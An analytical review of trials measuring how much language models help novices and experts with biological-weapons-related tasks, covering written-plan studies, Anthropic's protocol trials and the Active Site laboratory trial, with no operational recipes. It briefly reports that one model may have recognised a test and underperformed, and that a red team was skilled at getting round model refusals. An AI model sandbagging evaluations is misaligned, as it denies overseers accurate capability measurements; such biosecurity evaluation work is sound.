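# AI help with biological weapons: evidence from current models against arguments from capability trends

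## Two ways of arguing about AI help with biological weapons

Biological weapons are bacteria, viruses or toxins that people use to cause disease or death. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention prohibits them, and attacks have been rare. The deadliest in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* In the past few years, people have also begun to worry about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models have been trained on much of the published biology literature, and they might give untrained people some of a biologist's skills. AI companies, governments and independent research groups have tried to measure whether this is happening, but their results do not all agree.

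Two studies of February 2026 show the difficulty. On 18 February Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reported a trial by the non-profit Active Site, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks; of those with the internet alone, 6.6% did. Eight days later Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone on biology problems that people solve entirely at a computer. (The figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to over 17%.)

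Both studies tested novices, compared AI with the internet, and used models from roughly the same months of 2025. Their most obvious difference was the task. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two studies, reasonably concludes that the intellectual obstacles to dangerous biology are weakening faster than the physical ones. That conclusion reconciles the two studies' results, but it doesn't settle what to expect from the next model.

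### Uplift is a comparison

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with a stated baseline, usually the internet alone. A model's uplift therefore depends on the task, the people and the baseline. Suppose that some groups of 100 people try to write a workable plan for growing a harmless yeast, and other groups of 100 try to grow it.

| Successes out of 100 (invented) | Internet only | Older model | Newer model |
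|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, writing the plan | 10 | 25 | 30 |
| Experts, writing the plan | 80 | 84 | 88 |
| Novices, growing the yeast | 5 | 5 | 6 |

All of the following figures are correct, and any of them could be a headline. Novices writing a plan succeed three times as often with the newer model as with the internet, but only a fifth more often than with the older model. Experts improve by a factor of just 1.1, although eight more of them succeed. In lab work, the newer model helps one additional novice succeed, and a study of the older model would have found no uplift.

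Real studies vary in the same ways. A novice is a study participant with little or no laboratory training, but each team sets its own threshold. Hong and colleagues admitted people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and half of their participants came from biological fields. Zhang and colleagues relied on self-reported background, and most of their participants had scientific or technical training and could program. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, suggest that people with basic university training may gain more than novices, since they can ask better questions and judge the answers, while specialists mostly gain speed and breadth. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has collected oral histories of Cold War weapons programmes, says in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*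 that people who need a model's help cannot tell when its advice is bad.

The baseline can also be another model instead of the internet. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared how well the company's new model, Beam, and an existing model, Kimi K3, helped novices write a plan. This baseline is sensible for finding out what Beam's release adds when Kimi K3 is already available, but poor for finding out how far either model surpasses a search engine. Reflection concluded that neither model offered material help, but it also called the study statistically non-significant and noted that it included no laboratory work.

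AI systems have changed in kind as well as in quality. A chatbot answers typed questions in ordinary language, and chatbots became popular with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. An AI agent uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little human direction. Researchers were running early agents on GPT-4 in 2023. One of them, Coscientist, designed chemical reactions and carried them out on automated equipment, according to Chan and colleagues. Commercial agents became common in 2025. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told the publication Transformer that he expects people to ask agents their biological questions, and the agents to run specialised design software and explain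 the results in plain language. Studies of novices using a chatbot may be weak evidence of how much such agents would help.

### "No effect detected" and "large effect excluded"

A null result is a study result that does not distinguish the measured effect from zero. It does not prove that the effect is zero, though people often read it that way. A bathroom scale that is accurate to a kilogram will show no change when its owner picks up a letter, but it will if he picks up a suitcase. If the reading stays the same, he may have picked up a letter but not a suitcase. The useful thing to know about any null result is therefore the smallest effect the study could have detected.

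In Active Site's trial, only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI having cut novices' success rate to roughly a quarter or multiplied it by roughly two and a half. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial with so few successes had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. When they pooled the evidence from all the tasks, their best estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with an upper bound that was also 2.62.

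The trial detected no effect, but it could easily have missed a doubling. It does make a fivefold gain hard to believe. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly expresses some confidence that the effect was not large, and says a precise estimate would require a larger sample. The trial therefore doesn't show that AI gives no help in the laboratory, though it was large enough to be informative. This upper bound applies only to the people, tasks and mid-2025 models in the trial, and two quite different arguments start from that limitation.

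### The current-evidence argument

The current-evidence argument is the view that risk should be judged by the uplift that researchers have measured in systems that exist. In its strongest form it runs:

1. Anyone who claims that an AI system raises the risk of a biological attack owes a sound account of how it would do so, and a robust test of that account.
2. The test must compare the system with what people already have. Help that a search engine gives equally well adds no risk.
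3. An attack takes a chain of stages, from the idea through materials, equipment and laboratory work to release, and no harm follows unless the whole chain holds. Information helps mainly with the early stages.
4. Controlled tests have not shown that existing systems bring novices through the physical stages more often than the internet does.
5. Therefore nobody has good grounds to say that existing systems raise the risk much, and policy should follow measured uplift, changing when the measurements change.

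*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest statement of this argument, including the first three premises in nearly the form used here. Olvera's *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* emphasizes the third, arguing that AI helps substantially with research and planning, but that most of the difficult steps are manual and depend on the organism. Joe Torres, a senior author on the Active Site trial, told Hindustan Times that its findings should temper concern about people with no scientific background.

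The fourth premise is narrower than it used to be. In 2024 Peppin and colleagues could write that every published study with an internet baseline had found no significant uplift, even in gathering information and planning. The result of Zhang and colleagues makes that hard to maintain for computer work in general, and the argument now relies on the physical stages. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a proposal for common risk limits, likewise describes large uplift in information but low, uncertain uplift over the full chain. Peppin and colleagues also call the existing studies nascent and methodologically immature, which makes those studies better support for saying that no danger has been shown than for saying that none exists. They grant that future models may differ.

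### The trend argument

The trend argument is the view that risk should be judged by where measured capabilities are heading, because studies lag behind models. Its strongest form is:

1. Models' measured ability in biology has risen quickly, and on several written tests they now outscore specialists.
2. A careful laboratory trial takes longer than the interval between one model and its successor, so its result describes models that many users have already left behind.
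3. Better advice will bring more success at the bench, because some of the novices' failures come from wrong advice and because people can learn basic laboratory skills.
4. Safeguards take months to build, and a developer cannot recall a model once its parameters are public.
5. A successful attack could kill so many people that protection which comes too late costs far more than protection which comes too early.
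6. Therefore a weak result for one generation of models is no reason to treat the next as safe, and developers and governments should prepare before a trial demonstrates the danger.

Luca Righetti, another senior author on the Active Site trial, holds a version of this view. Writing for METR (2026), a group that measures what AI systems can do, he calls the null result very informative and reports that it led several people to lower their estimates of present risk. But he also notes that four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running. He wants developers to have tested safeguards ready by the time a trial shows they are needed, and he wants researchers to spend less effort proving today's systems safe and more learning to recognise a dangerous one. Two of the trial's senior authors stress such different lessons, which suggests that the dispute is not mainly about the data.

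In an essay that Transformer quotes, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, says he fears that there are many malicious but otherwise average people, and that if they are given an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it".

The argument from capability trends has a precedent in written tasks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the human studies since 2023. A randomised exercise published in 2024 found no significant uplift, a later trial put uplift from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 2.53 times, and the figure of 4.16 times followed in 2026. These results suggest that uplift is rising, but the tasks, participants and scoring changed along with the models, and Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift estimates from different types of study. Greater uplift on written tasks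 also does not establish greater uplift in laboratory work, an inference that only the argument's third premise supports.

### Where the two arguments part

The two sides agree on much. Neither side claims that mid-2025 chatbots enabled novices to complete the laboratory workflow, and Hong and colleagues themselves write that biosecurity policy cannot be a fixed decision based on current models. The two sides disagree on three matters.

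**Whether gains on written tests carry over to the laboratory.** Olvera makes the central point in *Tacit Knowledge* that AI makes a large difference if finding information is the hard part of building a weapon, and a smaller one, at least for now, if the hard part is physical work that depends on feel and years of practice. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the term lumps together very different skills. They argue that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques within weeks, whereas diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years, and that the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the trial's transcripts and found that the models had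 often given wrong advice of a kind that 2026 models no longer give. If that was a main cause of failure, the null result should weaken as models improve, but it may last for years if the main cause was novices' lack of practice. The commentary on the two February studies adds that this lack of practice would matter little if a novice designed the work with AI and left its execution to trained staff or an automated laboratory, which neither study tested.

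People who argue from current evidence can accept that AI progress will continue. They point out that future capabilities are extrapolated rather than measured, and that the measurements closest to a real attack have not climbed smoothly. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes uplift over the full chain as low and non-monotonic, with a dip at Claude Opus 4.6, but it also suggests that the model may have recognised the test and underperformed. The trend argument does not require any particular speed of progress. Sella Nevo of the research organisation RAND concedes in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* that nobody knows exactly how fast biological capabilities will advance, and takes this as a reason to build preventive infrastructure now.

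**What to assume in the meantime.** Peppin and colleagues want policy to focus on precise accounts of how harm would occur, and they object to mandatory assessments that lack scientific validity. Zhang and colleagues instead put the burden of proof on developers and governments, who they say must either show that deployed models do not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or adopt much stronger guardrails before wide release. More laboratory data would narrow the first two disagreements but would not settle this one, which also depends on how much needless restriction of legitimate biology a person will accept to avoid adopting safeguards too late.

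## Trials of written plans and answers, 2023 to 2026

Most studies of uplift involve no laboratory work. Researchers ask people to write a plan, a protocol or the answer to a technical question. All participants can use the internet, and some can also use an AI system. Researchers then have experts grade the results or check them against an answer key. The trials of 2023 and 2024 tested chatbots and found little benefit, or none distinguishable from chance. Later trials tested reasoning models, and several report that people with AI scored about twice as high as people without it, or higher. Better models probably explain part of the increase, but the trials differ in too many other ways to show how much.

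### The chatbot studies

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three groups of three or four students and instructors, none of them scientists, had one hour to find out whether chatbots would help untrained people to cause a pandemic. They used GPT-4, with a limit of 25 questions, and a range of other chatbots. Together the groups obtained the names of four viruses that specialists consider leading pandemic threats, references to published laboratory methods, and general advice on obtaining materials and outsourcing work they could not do themselves. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified those agents.

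The exercise had no comparison group limited to a search engine, and nobody scored the answers. It shows that chatbots of early 2023 would supply such information, but it doesn't show uplift, because the same people might have found the same papers with an hour of searching. The chatbots also left out an important requirement for making one of the four viruses, and a novice would have had trouble noticing. Soice and colleagues call the work a qualitative classroom exercise. They also concede that chatbots could not yet enable a non-expert to cause a pandemic, although they attribute this mainly to the lack of a publicly known virus that would reliably start one.

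In January 2024 RAND published a study with a comparison group, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). It was a red-team exercise, in which people play the part of attackers. Twelve teams of three researchers each worked on one of four scenarios, whose imaginary attackers ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per person, to write an operational plan. Four teams had only the internet, while the other eight also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023, which RAND did not name.

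Four biologists scored the plans for biological feasibility and four security specialists scored them for operational feasibility, both on a scale from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). A plan's viability was the geometric mean of the two scores (the square root of their product). A plan with a 9 for operations and a 1 for biology therefore gets a 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it a 5. The lower score is appropriate because a plan that is unworkable in either respect would fail.

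Teams without AI averaged 3.52 and teams with AI 3.30. If the models made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear in nearly two trials out of three (p = 0.64). Teams with one of the models scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored 0.56 points lower, but neither difference is distinguishable from zero. A 95% interval for the overall effect, calculated from the team scores published by Mouton and colleagues, runs from roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points, so the study could easily have missed a gain of half a point. The results are evidence against a gain large enough to turn these plans into good ones, since "satisfactory" begins at 7 and no plan came near it.

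Three extra teams worked on one of the scenarios. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and they came last and third from last of all fifteen teams, although they had AI. The third, which was skilled at getting round the models' refusals, came first with a score of 5.24. Judging by its chat logs, the AI probably had little to do with this result, as the members had read the scientific literature diligently and understood it well. Their plan also did not go through the joint discussion among markers, which had lowered the other plans' marks by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues infer that a team's make-up mattered more than its access to a model. That is a fair inference, but it also points to a weakness of the design, because differences among the other twelve teams can hide a modest effect of the AI.

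The conclusions were broader than these results. RAND announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor, but Walsh (2024) pointed out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the researchers had examined only the ability to write a plan.

### OpenAI's trial and the argument over its statistics

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with many more people and much shorter tasks. Fifty participants were experts with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Students with GPT-4 used the ordinary version, while experts used a helpful-only version, which has no refusal training and is used by testers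 to measure what a model can do.

Each participant worked alone on five written tasks, one for each stage from choosing an agent to releasing it, and most finished in about three hours. Specialists from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific marked the answers on scales of 1 to 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4. With the model, experts gained 0.88 points in accuracy and 0.82 in completeness, while students gained 0.25 in accuracy and 0.41 in completeness. GPT-4 neither saved time nor made the answers more inventive. OpenAI is rightly cautious about the gain in completeness, because models write at length, whereas a person with a search engine may find a detail without writing it down.

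None of the gains was statistically significant by OpenAI's standard, which became the main point of dispute. A researcher who runs twenty tests at the usual 5% level should expect about one "significant" result by luck. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. OpenAI applied it to separate tests for every measure, task and group of participants, but does not state the resulting threshold. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make fifty comparisons, so the threshold could have been as strict as 0.1%. OpenAI says in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that, with no correction.

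Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, discussed that footnote using OpenAI's published figures, without running a new test on the raw data. He wrote that the Bonferroni correction is meant for people who try many tests without a clear hypothesis, whereas this study set out to answer one obvious question, whether a language model makes people more accurate. Nine of the ten comparisons of accuracy went in the same direction, including all five among experts, which he likened to five coins all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. He also noted that on one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached 8 out of 10, the level OpenAI treated as concerning, compared with one of the 25 without it.

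Marcus is right about the main test. OpenAI itself says that a missed danger may do much more harm here than a false alarm, and a strict correction makes missed dangers more likely. His supporting arguments are weaker. The same experts did all five tasks, so the five results are not independent. And if GPT-4 made no difference, at least four of the five results would still favour it about one time in six. The fairest reading of the trial is that GPT-4 probably helped experts somewhat, by an amount the study could not estimate precisely, and that its effect on students was too small for a study of this size to detect.

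The marking scheme may also have hidden some help. A participant who missed an early step earned nothing for later steps in that part of the answer. Walsh observes that somebody who made one early mistake and got everything else right would score about the same as somebody who knew nothing. The rule is a sensible model of laboratory work, where an early failure stops the process, but a poor measure of how much people have learned.

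Neither 2024 study shows that chatbots were dangerous or gives strong evidence that they were useless. RAND later published a much more pessimistic view. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue from examples that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. Like the classroom exercise, these examples show what a model will provide, but not how much of it the user could have found anyway.

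### Novices with reasoning models

Zhang and colleagues tested that question directly, with much better models than the earlier trials had. Participants could use several at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and check one against another. The study had two parts. Ten people, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered six sets of written questions over two months, alternating between questions with AI and questions without it. The other 47, who could program, worked on two sets of longer tasks at the computer, each person either with AI or without it. Depending on the task set, they had between an hour and a half and 13 hours.

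The 95% interval around the headline ratio of 4.16 runs from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with AI did better than those with the internet alone on seven of the eight task sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), SecureBio's benchmark of 322 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments, they got 28% of a 60-question sample right, compared with 5% for the internet-only group. On similar questions about handling human pathogens, the figures were 41% and 10%. The widest gap, 78% to 17%, was on a coding task.

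Zhang and colleagues also report that novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four task sets that allow the comparison. On the VCT, the experts scored 22%. But the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. The comparison shows that novices with a good model and more time can match experts on written questions, but not how the two groups would compare under the same conditions.

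Novices with AI usually did worse than the AI alone, which was a less expected result. On a test of laboratory technique in molecular biology, for example, they scored 25%, while the models alone scored 49%. About four in five novices asked the models for direct answers to key questions, and a similar share tried to check what they were told. On questions with fixed answers, someone who always copied the best model's reply would match that model's score. For such questions, the trial therefore measures something close to the gap between the model's score and an untrained person's, minus whatever the person loses by doubting good answers or trusting bad ones. The shortfall may mean that practised users would gain more. It may also mean that the novices were copying answers without much understanding, which would matter as soon as a problem arose that the answer didn't cover.

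The one exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions on which novices with AI scored 28% and the best model scored 21%. This result is less reliable than the others because a few participants found questions from the set posted in full online.

AI gave no gain on the task set most like a long piece of dangerous planning, in which participants worked through the design of a virus in six steps. Those with only the internet scored 58% and those with AI scored 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone had received the key scientific paper beforehand, and Zhang and colleagues think this turned a search problem into a reading problem. If so, much of the help AI gave novices on other tasks was in finding and condensing the right material, and people who already have that material gain less. The team also accidentally left a required part out of the instructions,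 so this result is weak evidence either way.

thinkingaides, in *Novice Uplift?*, makes more of it, calling it the only task that tested dangerous capabilities and the one with the noisiest results. The first claim goes too far, since troubleshooting virology experiments is plainly relevant to misuse. The commentary's other complaint holds up better. A rise from 5% to 17% still leaves novices wrong five times out of six. The headline figure also depends on few people, because the same ten answered the questions in six of the eight sets. Alternating with and without AI removes differences of talent between the two conditions, but it cannot make ten people typical of novices in general.

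### Anthropic's planning trials

Anthropic runs its own trials and reports them in system cards, documents that describe how a developer tested a new model. These trials resemble RAND's exercise more closely than Zhang and colleagues' study does, because participants write whole plans.

The earlier series tested people without expert training. According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic chose the internet as the baseline because it is the most accessible alternative. This design produced the 2.53-times uplift for Claude Opus 4. In groups this small, one unusually able or idle participant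 can shift the average considerably.

Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 lists this trial, but the cards for its successors, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, list trials with experts instead of novices. The trials changed because Anthropic had already adopted the protections it associates with helping people with basic technical training, and the next decision depended on whether a model would also help much more capable groups. The change is a loss for anyone studying the trend, because the novice series ends just as the models become more interesting.

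In the main expert trial, people with doctoral-level training wrote a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Graders scored each protocol from 0 to 1 and counted how many of 18 possible critical failures it contained. Anthropic says even one critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable.

| Model in the AI group | Time allowed | Score with AI | Ratio to internet-only group | Critical failures out of 18 |
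|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | — | 0.403 | 1.32 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.498 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.668 | 1.97 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | — | 6.6 |

The first three rows appear to show steady progress, but the fourth doesn't fit the pattern. For the three models whose time limits are known, both the score and the ratio follow the number of days allowed more closely than the order of release. The group with two days did worst and the group with four did best. The ratio partly corrects for this, because each internet-only group had as much time as the AI group it was compared with. Dividing the scores by the ratios gives internet-only scores of about 0.27 with two days and 0.34 with four. Extra time seems to have helped people without AI too, which would explain why the ratio rose only from 1.82 to 1.97 while the raw score rose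 by a third.

The card for Opus 4.6 reports a score of 0.61 for the Opus 4.5 group, while the earlier card reported 0.668. This difference is about a third of the improvement over Opus 4 reported in the earlier card.

Anthropic also changed the threshold at which the trial would count as a warning. Before the Opus 4.5 trial, it had set two possible warning signs, either an uplift of more than two times, which the model narrowly missed, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures. For Opus 4.6, it lowered the failure limit to 1.8. Anthropic says the new figure better represents the obstacles people meet when they turn a complex protocol into physical work. Neither model had got below the old limit, so the change did not affect either result, but the average protocol must now be nearly free of critical failures before the trial counts as a warning.

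A second expert trial tested invention rather than accuracy. Twenty molecular biologists with doctorates had up to 20 hours over three days to design new biological procedures, with or without Claude. Those with Claude scored about twice as high as those without. However, the markers did not broadly judge any plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed, and the groups that used Opus 4.6 showed no statistically significant improvement over those that used Opus 4.5.

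Experts scored roughly twice as high with AI, but the average protocol written with Opus 4.6 still contained more than six mistakes, any one of which might have made it fail. Risk depends more on the best plan in a group than on the typical one, and one participant could have made very few mistakes even though the average was above six.

In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic states that Mythos 5 without safeguards can "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judges that the model falls short of its threshold for help with new kinds of weapon, but calls this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. This overall assessment draws on all the evidence together, so it can't be compared directly with the ratios in the table.

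### Whether better models explain the change

Part of the jump from "mild" to "fourfold" comes from the choice of measure. OpenAI reported average points on a ten-point scale, while Zhang and colleagues reported an odds ratio. On the task that Marcus singled out, the experts in OpenAI's study had four successes in 25 against one in 25. That gives an odds ratio of 4.6, slightly higher than the figure that caused alarm two years later. The comparison is unfair to the later study, because that study rests on far more answers and the OpenAI figure is a favourable result picked from a small table.

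The best evidence that the choice of model affects uplift comes from Anthropic's protocol trial, which changed the model but kept the task and type of participant much the same. Uplift rose from 1.32 times with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 1.82 times with Claude Opus 4. Both are reasoning models, so this is an improvement within that class. None of these trials compared a group using a 2023 chatbot with a group using a reasoning model on the same task, with the same time and marking. Such a trial would be simple to design and would settle much of the question.

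In its absence, other differences between the earlier and later trials compete with better models as explanations.

| Rival explanation | In its favour | Against it | Can the trials separate it from better models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time | Scores in Anthropic's protocol trial rise with the days allowed | The teams of Mouton and colleagues had up to 80 hours per person and showed no gain | Yes for the change since 2024; no within Anthropic's series |
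| Fewer refusals | One model in the 2024 red-team study refused many detailed questions; Anthropic tests versions without safeguards | The other model refused less and its teams scored lower; OpenAI's experts had a version that did not refuse and gained less than one point | Partly: refusals may have hidden some help, but removing them did not produce a large effect |
| Different scoring | Early trials averaged marks on a scale; Zhang and colleagues mostly counted answers that were entirely right | No trial marked old and new models' users on one scale | No |
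| Easier or narrower tasks | Gains are largest on short questions and bounded coding tasks | Experts writing long protocols for Anthropic also scored nearly twice as high with AI | Partly |
| Different participants | The 2024 red teams included experienced researchers; Zhang and colleagues tested novices | In OpenAI's trial, experts gained more than students | No |

Time is the easiest to rule out as the only explanation, because the study that allowed the most of it found no effect. In OpenAI's trial, students met more refusals than experts and gained less, but they also knew less biology, so the trial cannot show which difference mattered.

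The tasks in the study by Zhang and colleagues were hard for people, since novices with the internet alone got about 5% right. They were easier only in the sense that each had a definite answer of a sort that models are good at producing. RAND's scenarios required judgement about people, places and resources as well as biology, and nobody could look up the right answer. A model can be excellent at the first kind of task and mediocre at the second. The trials cannot separate the effect of the task from the effect of the scoring, because a change of task nearly always brings a new rubric.

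A model's release date is an unreliable guide to how much it would help with a dangerous plan, because models do not all improve at the same things. Zvi's *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the model's July 2026 system card, describes it as better than its predecessors across the board, but held back in cyber attack and biological threats, in part because Anthropic avoided the relevant training.

Still, the early finding of no uplift no longer holds for bounded questions, because an effect whose lower limit is 2.63 will not disappear under a different correction. The evidence on long expert protocols points the same way, though the groups are smaller and the results messier. The picture is less certain for whole attack plans of the kind that Mouton and colleagues commissioned. The nearest later equivalent is Anthropic's acquisition trial, and its result of 2.53 suggests that repeating the 2024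 study with current models would not give a null result again, but this remains a reasonable guess until somebody does so.

### What a written plan cannot show

None of these trials tested whether the plans worked. Markers compared each text with a rubric, which covered only what its designers had thought of. Mouton and colleagues say that they scored only planning and that carrying out a plan would probably be harder than writing it. Anthropic also warns that skill at writing protocols may correlate poorly with success in the real world.

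A written protocol's score could overstate or understate its chance of working in the lab. A protocol can earn full marks and still fail if its author can't tell when cells look healthy or when a step needs repeating. People using a protocol with several mistakes may eventually succeed because they notice the trouble, ask for advice and try again. Graders in the trials marked only a single final version. Marcus objected to OpenAI's study that a real group could spend much longer, work together and learn by trial and error.

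Scores on written answers can also depend on how well they are written. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, participants with AI gave longer answers with more explicit steps, and the model often appeared to have written the text. This makes no difference when answers are scored against a key. But when a person marks a plan for completeness, fluent detail may earn credit that a terse expert would miss, and a marker who isn't told which plans were written with AI may still be able to guess.

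Participants in OpenAI's trial found step-by-step methods and troubleshooting advice for dangerous agents with a quick internet search, more easily than the researchers had expected. Since biological attacks nevertheless remain rare, OpenAI infers that something other than a lack of information is more likely to stop people, such as a lack of laboratory access or practical expertise. It adds that this could change if contract laboratories become common.

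Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that a low benchmark score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is highly ambiguous. The same reasoning applies to trials with people, if they are large enough to detect an effect. A model that cannot help someone describe the work is unlikely to help them do it, at least through advice. If it can help them describe the work, whether it also helps them do it has to be tested in a laboratory. Anthropic admits that it does not know how uplift measured in its trials translates to the real world, or how much hands-on skill matters compared with theoretical knowledge. It has paid for longer studies to find out.

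## Trials in the laboratory

Few researchers have tested whether AI helps people with physical laboratory work, because such tests require a laboratory, safety staff and weeks of participants' time. Hong and colleagues describe earlier attempts as brief, or limited to ten people or fewer. Their own trial for Active Site is by far the largest, and it provides most of the evidence on novices doing laboratory work. People usually quote only its two headline success rates, which give a poor idea of what effects the trial makes unlikely and what effects it leaves open.

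### How the trial worked

The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its 153 participants, about four in five of them undergraduates, could attend 39 four-hour sessions, held five days a week. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly divided them into 76 people who could use only the internet and 77 who could also use AI.

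The first of the five tasks was a warm-up in measuring tiny volumes of liquid. Three core tasks represented the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that cannot copy itself unaided. The final task was to measure the amount of RNA in a sample. For each task, participants received a goal, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of materials that included some they did not need, but no instructions. They could try as often as they liked. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both groups, so the staff who assessed them did not know who had used AI.

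Members of the AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and switch between them. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, so classifiers cannot explain the weak result.

Passing all three core tasks was much easier than making a virus from scratch. Participants did not have to find equipment or buy materials, and they did not use the product of one task in the next. The organisers supplied the DNA for the virus task, for example. In other ways the trial was harder than real life. Participants had only eight weeks, could not study at home and could not ask other people for advice. Outside a trial, someone without AI could post a question on a forum or ring a friend. In this trial, only a language model could answer questions, which should have favoured the AI group.

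### Results for each task

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio of success rates | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
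| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The AI group did better at four of the five tasks, yet fewer of its members completed the core set. DNA assembly was one obstacle, as only 12 people managed it with AI and 14 without. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants can change the result, because only nine people completed the core set, four of them with AI. Two more completions in the AI group would have raised the ratio of its completion rate to the other group's from 0.79 to 1.18.

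AI probably did help people grow cells. In the full comparison, the gap of 14 percentage points narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions or finished early, 80% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without, which is significant by the usual standard (p = 0.025). Leaving out people with poor attendance can mislead if AI affects who stays, but that is a small worry here because the two groups lost almost equal numbers. A better objection is that Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several outcomes, because they considered each task a distinct skill. The Bonferroni correction, much disputed in OpenAI's trial, would have made the result non-significant. But people with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average, and typically needed three attempts instead of four. These measures overlap, so they are not independent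 confirmations, but they all point to a modest benefit.

The result for virus production is harder to interpret. The organisers lowered the pass mark after the trial because they had given participants too little DNA to reach the original mark. They did this before they learned who had used AI, so they cannot have chosen a mark to suit one group. Still, on an intermediate measure of the same task, 13% of each group passed, so the apparent gain of six points may be due to chance.

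Because there were so few successes, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a hierarchical model, a statistical method that treats the tasks as related and uses results from the others to inform the estimate for a task with few successes. The model estimated a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 85% that AI helps at all. For the core set as a whole, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The interval for the main result also has an upper limit of 2.62, but this is a coincidence, since the two intervals are for different quantities.

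The combined estimate is the best single summary of the trial, but it has weaknesses. The team chose the analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded. The method also moves the estimates for different tasks towards one another, which makes sense if AI helps with all of them to a similar degree. If AI helps people grow cells but misleads them about DNA, an average describes neither effect well. There is some reason to suspect this, because the models often gave participants wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task. Experts disagree about how far such errors, rather than a lack of practice in the lab, held the novices back.

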